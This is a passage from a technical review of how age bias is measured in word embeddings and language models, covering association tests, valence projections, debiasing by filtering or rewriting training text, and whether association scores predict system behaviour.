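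BERT's lack of an effect is weak evidence that it has no age bias. May and colleagues warn that SEAT can detect a bias but cannot show that there is none, and some of their other results are hard to believe. Testing gender associations with maths versus the arts should give similar results to testing them with science versus the arts. But in BERT, the p-value was .00001 for maths and .14 for science, and in GPT it was .89 for maths and .0001 for science. They suggest that their templates may carry more meaning than they intended, or that cosine similarity may not suit these models. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) also reports erratic SEAT results for BERT when the templates contain more context.

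### Sampling sentences from Reddit

In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) replaced the templates with sentences that people had written. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) uses 500 million Reddit comments from 2014. They pick a random sentence for every name and every pleasant or unpleasant word, take the word's vector from that sentence, and calculate d as in a WEAT. They repeat this 10,000 times with different sentences.

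They then pool the results with a random-effects model, a statistical method for combining studies whose true effects may differ. Each round counts as a study:

pooled d = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Here Vᵢ is the variance within a round and σ² is the variance between rounds. CEAT uses the variance of the names' associations as Vᵢ. These associations are small differences between cosines, so Vᵢ is probably tiny compared with σ². If so, all the rounds have nearly the same weight, and the pooled figure is close to a simple average.

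The table gives the age effects from two versions of the test, one with separate random sentences for each model and one with the same sentences for all models. Positive values indicate a bias in favour of young names. The last column gives the result for flowers and insects, with separate sentences for each model.

| Model | Age, separate sentences | Age, same sentences | Flowers and insects |
|---|---|---|---|
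| ELMo | 0.11 | 0.24 | 1.40 |
| BERT | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| GPT | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| GPT-2 | −0.16 | −0.14 | 0.14 |

Guo and Caliskan report that CEAT finds evidence of every bias they tested, but the evidence for age bias is weak. Only one of the eight age effects reaches 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect, and three of the eight favour the old.

Seven of the eight p-values are below 10⁻¹⁷, but this mostly reflects the number of rounds, which the researchers chose. The standard error shrinks with the square root of that number, so 10,000 rounds can make even an effect of 0.01 significant. When they used 1,000 rounds, the age effect in BERT was no longer significant.

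For GPT with the shared sentences, the published p-value implies that the results of single rounds had a standard deviation of about 0.5 around their mean of 0.04. If those results followed a bell curve, about 47% of the rounds favoured old names.

Nearly everyone prefers flowers to insects, so the last column is a useful check on the method. ELMo, BERT and GPT pass it easily, which makes their weak age effects more credible. GPT-2 barely passes, and in another test it placed weapons closer to pleasant words than it did musical instruments (−0.27), so its result favoring old names deserves little weight.

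The Reddit sentences may also weaken the effects. The vector for "love" could come from "I'd love to, but I can't", and the one for "terrible" from a comment that a film wasn't terrible. Another explanation, from Guo and Caliskan, is that a vector that adapts strongly to its context has less room for general associations. They found the least bias overall in GPT-2, whose vectors depend heavily on context.

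### GPT-2 and vectors that point the same way

Wolfe and colleagues applied their multilevel test to the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, which have 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used the 2017 word lists and put each word after "This is".

| | Smallest GPT-2 | Largest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Young names, mean cosine with pleasant words | .97 | .27 |
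| Young names, mean cosine with unpleasant words | .97 | .25 |
| Old names, mean cosine with pleasant words | .98 | .24 |
| Old names, mean cosine with unpleasant words | .98 | .24 |
| Effect size for young names alone | −0.31 | 0.56 |
| Effect size for old names alone | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Effect size d, young against old | −0.44 | 1.27 |
| Effect size d, flowers against insects | 0.42 | 1.65 |

Only the two comparisons in the bottom right of the table, 1.27 and 1.65, are significant. Both versions of GPT-2 were trained on the same web pages, so what people wrote about the old can't explain the change from −0.44 to 1.27. The very high cosines in the smallest model are a more likely cause.

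Anisotropy means that nearly all the vectors in a space point in almost the same direction. The usual cause is a few very large numbers that are much the same in every vector. Suppose that in an invented space "Tiffany" is (2, 1), "joy" is (1, 0) and "war" is (0, 1). The cosine of "Tiffany" is .89 with "joy" and .45 with "war". Now add a third number, 20, to all three vectors:

cos(Tiffany, joy) = (2 + 0 + 400) / (√405 × √401) = .9975

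cos(Tiffany, war) = (0 + 1 + 400) / (√405 × √401) = .9950

The first two numbers, which carry the meaning, are the same as before, but the difference between the cosines has shrunk from .45 to .0025, and the difference between the angles from 37 degrees to less than two.

If all the differences shrank in proportion, d would stay the same. But the large numbers in real vectors also vary slightly from word to word, sometimes for reasons unrelated to meaning. Variation that is negligible next to a difference of .45 can easily exceed one of .0025. Dividing by the tiny spread then turns this noise into an ordinary effect size.

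The −0.44 is therefore meaningless as a measure of age bias, and it wasn't significant. The smallest model also showed no significant bias towards flowers over insects, and it showed a slight bias towards weapons over musical instruments (−0.20). Guo and Caliskan also compared top-layer vectors from this version of GPT-2 by cosine, so the low bias they found in it may be partly due to anisotropy.

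In the largest GPT-2, the cosines vary about as much as they do in static embeddings. Young names are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones (0.56), but the difference is not significant with only eight words of each kind. Old names are about equally close to both. The overall effect of 1.27 is close to the 1.21 in GloVe, but the unstandardised gap is about .02, half that in GloVe. Because the published cosines have only two decimals, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to .04.

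### Measuring valence along a learned direction

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues replaced cosines with a direction that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. They gave each model 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, one at a time, and trained a linear support vector classifier on the vectors. This kind of classifier finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two groups. The valence direction u is at right angles to the boundary, and the valence of any vector v is its projection onto u:

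valence of v = (v · u) / (u · u)

In the invented example, the classifier separates "joy" (1, 0, 20) from "war" (0, 1, 20) along the direction (1, −1, 0). The third number gets no weight because it is the same for both words. "Tiffany" therefore has a valence of (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, whether its third number is 20 or 2,000.

Their age test uses phrases without names. Each phrase has one word from each of 12 pairs, such as young or old, thin or fat, and affluent or destitute, followed by "person", which gives 2¹², or 4,096, combinations. Half contain "young", and the other half are the same phrases with "old" instead. The researchers projected the top-layer vector of "person" from every phrase onto the valence direction. The effect size is the mean valence with "young" minus the mean with "old", divided by the standard deviation over all the phrases.

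This test is much like a swap test, but it measures the valence of a vector instead of a sentiment score. Because the measured word is always "person", rare names can't distort the result. "Old" also clearly describes a person here, so uses like "old shoes" and "old movies" should affect the result less than in a static embedding.

The researchers tested the transformers GPT-Neo, RoBERTa, ALBERT, XLNet and T5. RoBERTa and ALBERT are variants of BERT, XLNet learns to predict words in varying orders, and T5 turns one text into another. The table also shows how well valence scores for single words, computed by cosine and by projection, correlate with people's ratings. The last column is explained below the table.

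| Model | Correlation with ratings, cosine | Correlation with ratings, projection | Age effect d | Share of variance due to age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | .56 | .81 | 0.50 | 6% |
| RoBERTa | .33 | .48 | 0.33 | 3% |
| T5 | .78 | .83 | 0.30 | 2% |
| XLNet | .39 | .74 | −0.67 | 11% |
| ALBERT | .53 | .73 | −0.68 | 12% |

Projections match human ratings better than cosines do in all five models. All the age effects have p-values below 10⁻³⁰, which is unsurprising with 4,096 phrases, so the share of variance is a better guide to their importance. Every age word appears with every combination of the other words, so the choice between "young" and "old" accounts for d² / 4 of the variance in the valence of "person". In GPT-Neo, this is 0.50² / 4, or about 6%, compared with 30% for the choice between "affluent" and "destitute".

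Three of the five models show a bias towards the young and two show a stronger bias towards the old, with an average effect of −0.04. In discussing how biases combine, Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues describe "person" as more pleasant after "young", but this is true of only three of the models. The results from the other two are hard to dismiss as bad measurements, because those models' valence scores match human ratings much better than the scores from RoBERTa, one of the three models biased towards the young.

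Those ratings are for single words, however, whereas the test phrases use 12 adjectives in a row, which hardly anyone does when describing a person. The age word always comes first, with 11 other words between it and "person", and the researchers acknowledge that the order could affect the results. In GPT-Neo, "person" was on average on the unpleasant side of the boundary with either age word, but further from the boundary with "old". Words such as "stupid" and "destitute", each of which appears in half of the phrases, may have moved it to that side.

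The test also represents age with a single pair of words. In static embeddings, the choice of words could remove or reverse the age effect, so the test would be worth repeating with "older" and "younger", or with stated ages such as 30 and 75.

### Newer language models

These tests need a model's internal vectors, which companies often keep private. Guo and Caliskan had access to GPT-3 but could not test it because OpenAI didn't provide its vectors. Research on newer models therefore mainly covers those that anyone can download.

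Zhang and colleagues used the projection method on four such models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The valence scores correlated with human ratings at .75 to .87. The phrases again combined 12 pairs of words, including "young" and "old". The researchers first asked each model whether a phrase matched common expectations. They then told it to reconsider, in some versions explicitly telling it to avoid stereotypes, and measured how the valence of "person" changed.

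Reconsidering reduced the variance across phrases by 73% to 88%, depending on the model. This figure combines all 12 pairs, so it can't show whether "old" lowers the valence of "person". Even without explicit guidance, the variance fell by 55% to 82%, so some of the reduction may come from repeating the phrase later in a conversation.

The results for individual word pairs look less encouraging. The standardised gap between the two words narrowed in only 53% of cases in Llama 3.1 and 70% in Qwen2.5, and Zhang and colleagues warn that reconsidering can amplify some biases. But this gap, like d, is divided by the standard deviation, which halves when variance falls by 75%. If the unstandardised gap between "young" and "old" also halved, the standardised gap would stay the same, and if it shrank by less than half, the standardised gap would grow. The unstandardised gaps would therefore be a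 better test of whether an age bias had become stronger.

### Agreement with static embeddings

Static embeddings mostly favour the young, although the size of the effect varies widely. Language models are less consistent. Results for the largest GPT-2 model are closest to those for GloVe, while GPT-Neo, RoBERTa and T5 show smaller effects in the same direction. ELMo slightly favours the young, BERT shows almost no effect, and ALBERT and XLNet favour the old.

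Even GloVe and the largest GPT-2 agree only partly, because old names are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones in GloVe but about equally close to both in GPT-2.

The version of ALBERT in the valence test was trained on some of the same collections as RoBERTa and XLNet, yet RoBERTa favours the young while ALBERT and XLNet favour the old. Differences in training text therefore probably don't explain why the models disagree. A model's design, its training method and the way researchers read its vectors seem to matter at least as much. This makes an age effect in a language model weaker evidence about writers' attitudes than one in a static embedding, although it could still affect systems built on that model.

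The choice of method may also explain some of the disagreement. The tests on ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2 used names and cosines, while the valence study used "young" and "old" on five other models, so the results can't separate the effect of the model from that of the method. Running both tests on the same models would help. The bloggers' 121 sentence pairs would suit the valence method well, since they are much closer to ordinary writing than a string of 12 adjectives.

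## Changing the training data or the vectors to remove age bias

The tests described so far used finished tools and embeddings that differ in their training text, training method and design, so it is hard to tell what causes an age bias. Experiments that change one of these and keep the rest the same can show more directly whether it affects the gap between old and young. They also test possible remedies. One experiment almost closed an age gap in a sentiment tool, but success was almost certain with that kind of tool.

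### A classifier that never saw "old" or "young"

In the third phase of their 2018 study, Díaz and colleagues trained three classifiers of the same kind on different sets of tweets from the training data of Sentiment140, one of the tools in their swap test. That data contains more than a million tweets, which a program had labelled positive or negative by their emoticons. They trained the first classifier on all the tweets, the second on only the 13,781 that contained "old" or "young", and the third on the rest.

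The researchers decided in advance how to interpret each outcome. A gap in the first two classifiers but not in the third would suggest that the age tweets caused it. If the third had the largest gap, the likely cause would be a shortage of examples about age. If leaving out the age tweets made no difference, the bias would have to come from the other tweets.

All three were bag-of-words classifiers, which count the words in a text and ignore their order. They used logistic regression, like the invented classifier that scored the friendly neighbour. Each gave a probability of a positive label for each of 169 of the bloggers' sentences containing "old", and for the same sentences with "old" replaced by "young".

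| Training tweets | Mean probability with "old" | Mean probability with "young" | Gap (95% interval) | p | Extra positive labels with "young" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | .5196 | .5867 | .0671 (.023 to .111) | .003 | 23 |
| Only those with "old" or "young" | .4492 | .5161 | .0669 (.023 to .111) | .003 | 41 |
| All the others | .5608 | .5671 | .0063 (−.038 to .050) | .78 | 2 |

The last column is partly inferred. The paper gives increases of 13.61%, 24.26% and 1.18% in the likelihood of a positive label, which match 23, 41 and 2 sentences out of 169. The second classifier changed more labels than the first although its gap was the same size, probably because more of its probabilities were close to the cut-off of 0.5.

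Díaz and colleagues conclude that the bias came from the labels of the age tweets and that removing those tweets can remedy it. This is true of their classifier, but the third result was close to guaranteed. A bag-of-words classifier has weights only for words in its training text and skips all others. In the invented example, "old" had a weight of −0.8 and "young" +0.3. Without those two weights, and with the others unchanged, both versions of the sentence about the neighbour have the same sum and the same probability:

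z = 1.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.4, probability 0.80

The gap would have closed in the same way if people had tweeted about old age only with affection. A shortage of examples about age could not have caused a gap in this kind of classifier, because a word with no examples has no effect.

Strictly speaking, the gap should have been zero. The remaining .0063 may come from "older" and "younger". A bag-of-words classifier treats these as separate words from "old" and "young", and a search for "old" and "young" could miss them.

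The intervals are also wider than they should be. Replacing "old" with "young" changes z by the same amount in every sentence, so nearly all the differences have the same sign, and a paired test would give a very narrow interval. The researchers say they used a paired test, but the published figures match a test that treats the two sets of sentences as unrelated. The p-value of .78 is therefore weak evidence that the gap closed, and the way the classifier works is much better evidence.

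A check described in a footnote is more informative because its result was not predictable. "Old" in the tweets could refer to phones and shoes as well as people, so the researchers also trained a classifier on 1,550 tweets with phrases such as "young man" and "older people". They report that the outputs were similar but give no figures. If the outputs were similar, tweets about worn-out objects are not the main reason for the low weight of "old".

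The tweets' labels came from emoticons rather than people, so prejudiced labellers can't explain the bias either. People used sad emoticons more often in tweets with "old" than in tweets with "young". Some of the sad tweets with "old" may have come from 25-year-olds complaining about a birthday, but the classifier would count them as evidence that a sentence about a pensioner is negative.

### What the filtered classifier loses

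The filter removed less than 1.4% of the tweets, but these included those most relevant to opinions about ageing. The third classifier can still learn that "love" is positive and "hate" negative from other tweets, but it learns nothing from what people say about being old, which is what a researcher studying the bloggers would want it to classify.

Other age words, such as "elderly" and "grandma", keep their weights. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that their method deals only with explicit mentions of age and does not address coded language or stereotypes.

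They report no accuracy figures for any of the three classifiers. This is a serious omission, because a classifier that gave every sentence a probability of 0.5 would have no age gap and would be useless. Deleting only the two words from the classifier's vocabulary would have closed the gap just as well and kept everything else in the 13,781 tweets. Comparing the accuracy of the two versions would show how much the filter reduces accuracy.

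Díaz and colleagues also doubt that the method would work as well in models sensitive to word order and grammar, such as recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Many of these models also start from embeddings trained on other text, so "old" has a vector even if the labelled examples never contain it. If that vector lies near "frail" and the classifier has learned that "frail" is negative, it may score "old" as negative too. Removing examples about age could make this worse, because the training data would then contain no examples to correct that score.

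They also propose that older people label the training text. They argue that a score from a classifier trained on tweets estimates how those Twitter users would interpret a sentence, and older bloggers might interpret it differently. For example, the bloggers would presumably label "Go gray!" as positive.

Díaz and colleagues did not test this idea. Testing it would take money and technical skill, and only one of the trained classifiers in their swap test had both public training data and a program that others could retrain. Older people may share the same prejudices, so a fair test would have older and younger people label the same sentences, train a classifier on each set of labels, and compare the classifiers' age gaps.

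### Rewriting people's ages in the training text

Researchers can change mentions of age instead of deleting them, so that young and old people appear in similar contexts in the training text. Qian and colleagues rewrote RoBERTa's training text with their program, which changes the gender, race or age of people mentioned in a passage. They then trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. The rewritten passages replaced the originals, so the amount of text stayed the same.

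They compared the two models on two tests that report results for age separately. HolisticBias puts descriptions of people into template sentences and counts how many pairs of descriptions the model gives significantly different likelihoods, so a lower count is better. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model rates the more stereotyped sentence in a pair as more likely, and the ideal is 50%.

| Age results | RoBERTa, 16 GB of text | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
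|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias | 42.9% | 38.9% | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 50.6% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 63.2% |

Rewriting improved two of the four age results and worsened the other two. With the smaller text collection, the HolisticBias result improved and the CrowS-Pairs result worsened, while the larger collection showed the reverse. The CrowS-Pairs figures would fit a set of 87 sentence pairs. If so, the changes are only 11 pairs in one direction and 3 in the other. All four gender results, by contrast, improved. The share of association tests with significant results also fell, from 53.5% to 40.0% and from 60.0% to 36.7%, but these figures combine several kinds of bias.

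Qian and colleagues suggest that age is harder to rewrite because people express it in so many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago" and "I am a child". Another likely reason is that the program changes one demographic word at a time, together with any words that refer to the same person. In a passage with ten pronouns and one mention of age, it will usually change a pronoun and leave the age unchanged.

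The rewriting did little harm to accuracy. FairBERTa's average score on six language tasks was slightly higher than RoBERTa's, whether the models were trained on the smaller or the larger text collection. On film-review sentiment, FairBERTa's accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower than RoBERTa's with the smaller collection and 1.1 points higher with the larger.

The researchers also rewrote the labelled film reviews and kept their labels. In the label-change test described earlier, this lowered the share of changed labels for three of four classifiers and raised it for one. Each difference probably amounts to only one to four sentences, and only about a third of the test sentences had a change of age.

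Rewriting text also creates errors. Four experts checked 300 of the human rewrites that the program learned from and found changed facts in 44.7% and incomplete or incorrect changes in 25.7%. One rewrite called a character's parents "young adult parents", a phrase few writers would use. The method also weakens true associations, not only unfair ones. If it makes half the patients with arthritis young, a model will learn less about stereotypes but also less about arthritis.

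Swapping only the obvious words doesn't remove a bias. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips took 75 pairs of gendered words, such as "he" and "she", and replaced each occurrence in Wikipedia with its opposite half the time. A GloVe embedding trained on the new text still had a gender effect of 1.16, down from 1.62. The swaps didn't change first names or anything else that indicates gender. Swapping "old" and "young" would likewise leave other signs of age, such as the name "Ethel" and mentions of pensions and grandchildren.

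### Removing an age direction from the vectors

Retraining is expensive, and the original text is often unavailable. A cheaper method changes the finished vectors. It takes a direction that represents age, scaled to length 1, and subtracts each word's component along it:

w′ = w − (w · v)v

In the invented space, the old–young direction is (0, 1, 0), so the method sets the second number of every vector to zero.

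| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| old | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 0, 2) |
| young | (2, −1, 2) | (2, 0, 2) |
| frail | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |
| lively | (2, −2, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |

"Frail" is now equally close to "old" and "young", and so is "lively". But "old" and "young" now have the same vector, which would be a problem for almost any use of the embedding. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers and would keep some difference between the two, but the method still removes part of what the words mean. Some versions for gender therefore leave words such as "mother" and "queen" unchanged. A version for age would need a similar list of exceptions, perhaps including "grandmother" and "teenager".

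Dev and Phillips tried the method on age, using the difference between the average vectors of young and old names as the direction. They built the direction from half the names, ran a WEAT on the other half, and averaged the results over three such splits.

| Names compared | Effect size d before | Effect size d after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American and African American | 1.803 | 0.425 | 76% |
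| European American and Hispanic | 1.461 | 0.480 | 67% |
| Young and old | 0.915 | 0.704 | 23% |

The method removed most of the effect in the two tests of race and ethnicity but less than a quarter of the age effect, probably because of the names used to build the age direction. WordBias later used the same names, which match people's judgements of age poorly, so a direction built from about five names for each age group may have little to do with age. Removing it would then leave most of the age association in place. A direction built from "old" and "young", or from matched pairs such as "older" and "younger", would be a better test.

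A stronger reduction might still be misleading. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined vectors from which other researchers had removed a gender direction. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations in the original embedding and used a program to sort the new vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the original male and female associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, where chance would give 50%.

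This is possible because removing a direction hardly changes how close words are to each other. "Nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier can learn from the whole group without using any explicitly gendered word.

Gonen and Goldberg argue that such methods mostly hide bias. Their evidence is strong for gender, but it comes from the words with the strongest associations, where bias is easiest to recover. Some of these words, such as "breastfeeding", reflect facts about women more than prejudice. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* also reports that names still cluster by gender after debiasing, but that the most gendered clusters have far fewer significant associations with other words. Debiasing therefore does more than change a test score.

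Neither study tested age. The objection probably applies at least as strongly to age, because so many words are linked to it through health, work and family. "Pension", "arthritis" and "widow" would still lie near one another after the old–young direction was removed. Repeating the experiment with the 1,000 words at the two ends of that direction would be easy.

Later methods are designed to remove more of the bias. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, describe one that removes directions repeatedly instead of once. Their own method needs no lists of old and young words. It trains a small neural network to keep the useful information in a word's vector while bringing the vector closer to the word's dictionary definition, which they assume is unbiased. That assumption is awkward for age because a definition of "senile" has to mention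 decline in old age. The method would probably keep that link, though perhaps it should.

Age bias has been no easier to remove from contextual embeddings. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) reports that an existing method for erasing age information from a multilingual BERT model barely changed the gap between age groups in English hate-speech detection, which was 9.1 points before and 8.8 to 9.5 after. Researchers have also used age directions in image generators. *DebFilter* (2026) describes a filter that learns how adding "old" changes a prompt and can apply that change in reverse.

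### Telling an embedding model that age is unknown

Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, tried adding a sentence to the text. The study covers 19 models that turn a whole text into one vector, including specialised search models and several large language models. The basic text says that somebody wants information about a person with a given character trait. A second version adds "This person's age is unknown." A model that takes this sentence into account should no longer associate the trait with an age.

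The test uses its own lists of 22 terms for old age, such as "elderly", "retiree" and "granny", and 21 for youth, such as "teenager", "student" and "novice". It also lists traits supposed to suggest old age, including "wise", "forgetful" and "stubborn", or youth, including "energetic", "tech-savvy" and "innocent". For each trait, Uriot checked whether the text lay closer to the old-age terms or the youth terms. The score is the share of traits on the expected side.

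Nine of the 19 models had a score significantly above one half at the 5% level without the extra sentence. Nine also did with it, though not quite the same nine, and the average score was .66 both times. Stating an age worked much better. "This person is old" moved the traits to the old side in almost every model, and "This person is young" moved nearly all the traits to the young side in 14 models.

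Uriot concludes that these models can represent a stated age but not a neutral statement about age. For gender and wealth, the neutral sentence often moved everything towards women or the poor, which Uriot calls over-compensation. The age results show little sign of this.

A model can score about one half without being balanced. In four models, every trait stayed closer to the old terms even when the text described the person as young. If these models did the same with the basic text, they would get all the "old" traits right and all the "young" ones wrong, and score about one half. This is probably why several weaker models appear unbiased. Uriot found that models with better general performance tended to show stronger biases, and suggested that weaker ones fail to capture subtle relationships of every kind.

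A second method in the study gives a slightly better result. Uriot built an age direction from 22 word pairs and correlated the traits' positions on it with ratings by ten volunteers. The correlation was significant in ten models with the basic text and in four with "age is unknown". Across those ten models, the average correlation fell from .62 to .53. But "This person is old" reduced it further, to .39, so much of the reduction may come from adding any sentence about age, which leaves the trait with less influence on the vector.

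Both methods measure stereotypes rather than pleasantness. "Wise" and "senile" both count towards old age, so a model could get a high score even if it associates old people mainly with wisdom. Some of the links also come from the words themselves, since "old-fashioned" contains "old" and "novice" describes experience as much as age.

Since the models do respond to a stated group, Uriot suggests a workaround for search that does not change the vectors. The program searches once for each group and combines the results. An age version would search for an old person and then for a young one. Uriot tested this only on gender, with 20 short texts, 15 of them relevant. The combined search found all 15. An ordinary search limited to ten results missed five, but any search with that limit would have missed at least that many.

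## Whether association scores predict what a system does

Researchers who have measured associations and outputs in the same systems have mostly found weak or inconsistent correlations between the two. Nearly all of these studies concern gender, race or religion, so they are only indirect evidence about age. The one correlation for age is .98, but it comes from just two groups.

### A tool that adds up associations

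The link between association scores and what a system does is easiest to see in a sentiment tool that learns nothing from labelled examples. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) imagine such a tool in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the paper that introduced the WEAT. The tool scores each word by how much closer it lies to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, then adds up the scores. They call it a straw man, but correctly argue that if European American names have more pleasant associations than African American ones, a film review will score higher when the actor has a European American name.

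The same argument works for age. In the earlier invented example, "Tiffany" had an association of .10 and "Ethel" one of .06. Suppose a review says that one of them "gives a moving performance", and that "moving" has an association of .09, "performance" .03 and the other words 0:

Tiffany: .10 + .09 + .03 = .22

Ethel: .06 + .09 + .03 = .18

The gap of .04 equals the difference between the two names' associations, whatever else the review contains. If the tool labels scores above .20 as positive, changing the actor changes the label. In a long review full of praise, the same gap would rarely affect the label.

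The effect size d would not predict the change in score, because the tool never divides by a standard deviation.

### How learned weights change the gap

A classifier built on embeddings learns a weight for each number in the vectors instead of using the associations directly. Suppose each vector has only two numbers: "joy" is (1, 1), "war" is (−1, −1), "Tiffany" is (0.8, 0.6) and "Ethel" is (0, 1). The cosine with "joy" is .99 for "Tiffany" and .71 for "Ethel", and the cosines with "war" are −.99 and −.71. "Tiffany" therefore scores higher than "Ethel" on an association test. The table shows how three classifiers with different weights would score the four words.

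| Weights | "joy" | "war" | "Tiffany" | "Ethel" | Gap between the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | −2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | −3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

All three classifiers use the same vectors, and all score "joy" as positive and "war" as negative. But the first scores the name Tiffany as more positive than Ethel, the second scores the two names equally, and the third scores Ethel as more positive. A test on the vectors alone therefore could not distinguish between the classifiers.

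A classifier learns its weights from labelled examples. The closer those weights are to the direction from unpleasant to pleasant words, the more closely the classifier's scores will follow the associations. A sentiment classifier's weights are probably closer to that direction than those of a program that sorts biographies by occupation, so associations with pleasantness may matter more in sentiment analysis than in most other tasks.

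### Embeddings made more and less biased

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* reports the largest test on static embeddings, with hundreds of trained models. The researchers trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and made them more or less biased. They either removed some stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences from the training text, or moved selected words closer together or further apart in the finished embedding. After each change, they ran a WEAT, trained a system on the new vectors and compared its errors for different groups.

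The systems detected hate speech in English and Spanish and resolved coreference in English, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased coreference system might fail to link "she" to a farmer. The study covers bias related to gender and, in Spanish, to migrants, but not to age. It presents its results as 32 scatterplots rather than a table of correlations, and no relationship holds across all of them.

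The clearest link was in coreference, where word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation and fastText showed none. In English hate-speech detection, the correlation with recall, the share of hateful tweets that the system catches, was moderately positive when the researchers had adjusted the vectors after training and moderately negative when they had edited the training text.

The Spanish test on migrants is the closest to the usual age test, because both compare two sets of first names with pleasant and unpleasant words. Its scores showed no overall link with errors in detecting hate speech against migrants. This is weak evidence against a link, since first names are rare in tweets and the Spanish experiments had fewer data points. Rare names are also a problem in age tests.

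The two measures may also have been too different to correlate. A WEAT on careers and a detector of abuse against women both concern gender, but a change in one needn't affect the other. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT words taken from the data used to test each system. The correlations were then moderate to high for coreference but still close to zero for hate speech. A good WEAT score still didn't guarantee a fair system, since the coreference system had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, even with a WEAT score of 0.

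### Nineteen language models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, XLNet and GPT-2. They measured associations with CEAT and with the probabilities that a model gives to pleasant and unpleasant words after a mention of a group. They then measured false alarms in toxicity and hate-speech detection, and the toxicity and sentiment of text that the models wrote. The study covered gender, race and religion, but not age.

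The 24 correlations range from −.58 to .73 and average about .01, and 13 are negative. Each one is imprecise because it is based on only 12 models, after seven that were unsuited to writing text were left out. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about .58 to be significant.

Cao and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was testing for pleasantness and then measuring toxicity, so they reran CEAT with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words. The table shows how the correlations with the three toxicity measures changed.

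| Output | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | −.12 to .04 | −.06 to .08 | .28 to .42 |
| Hate-speech detection | −.12 to .17 | −.05 to .49 | .23 to .43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | .21 to .91 | .41 to .41 | .19 to .56 |

Eight of the nine correlations rose, and their average went from .11 to .39. For the sentiment of generated text, the original pleasantness words worked better for gender and race, but not for religion. This is good evidence that mismatched words make the link between association scores and a system's behavior look weaker than it is, but an average of .39 would still be too low for judging a particular model.

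Cao and colleagues summarise a model's bias as the variance of its scores across groups, which ignores direction. A model that favours the old would get the same score as one that favours the young by the same amount. This is a drawback for research on age because published age effects in language models go in both directions. An age version of the study would have to record which group each model favours.

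Noise is another reason for low correlations. If half of the variation in each measure is random error, a true correlation of .6 will appear as about .3:

.6 × √(.5 × .5) = .3

Association tests on language models are noisy. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that they often disagree with one another when researchers change the templates or the method of extracting vectors. Two tests that disagree about which models are biased can't both be good predictors of the same behaviour. The paper recommends testing the finished task as well. It makes a partial exception for the method of Tan and Celis, which seemed to correlate well with at least one kind of bias in outputs.

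### Bias from the labelled examples

Fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on labelled examples, can introduce its own bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found this when they fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks.

The two tasks were predicting a person's occupation from an online biography and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. For the toxicity task, the researchers had RoBERTa fill the gap in sentences that described someone from a particular group, and measured how negative its suggestions were. They then checked how often the fine-tuned classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned the group as toxic. They describe the 50 group terms as covering gender, race, ethnicity, sexuality and religion, and do not analyse age separately.

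The associations and the errors were correlated at .59 across the 50 terms in the toxicity task, and at .43 across 28 occupations in the other task. But when the researchers fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa that had not been trained on ordinary text, its pattern of errors correlated with the original pattern at .93 for occupations and .64 for toxicity. The labelled examples alone could therefore produce most of the pattern.

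Steed and colleagues conclude that bias in the labelled examples explains most of the link between associations and errors. Their regressions support this for occupations, where the coefficient for association changes from slightly positive (.043) to slightly negative (−.068) once they control for the share of women in each occupation. In the toxicity task, controlling for how often each term appears in toxic comments barely changes the coefficient (.569 to .568). The labelled examples have a larger effect on errors overall, but they do not account for the link with association. With a second measure of association, however, the coefficient falls from .40 to .29 and is no longer significant, so the question remains open.

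In another experiment, relevant to the filter that Díaz and colleagues applied to tweets, Steed and colleagues removed all mentions of the group terms from the labelled comments. In the version with no earlier training, the new pattern of errors had almost no correlation with the original (.09), but in ordinary RoBERTa the correlation was still .93. This supports Díaz and colleagues' doubt about using the filter on more complex models, since RoBERTa evidently kept associations from its earlier training.

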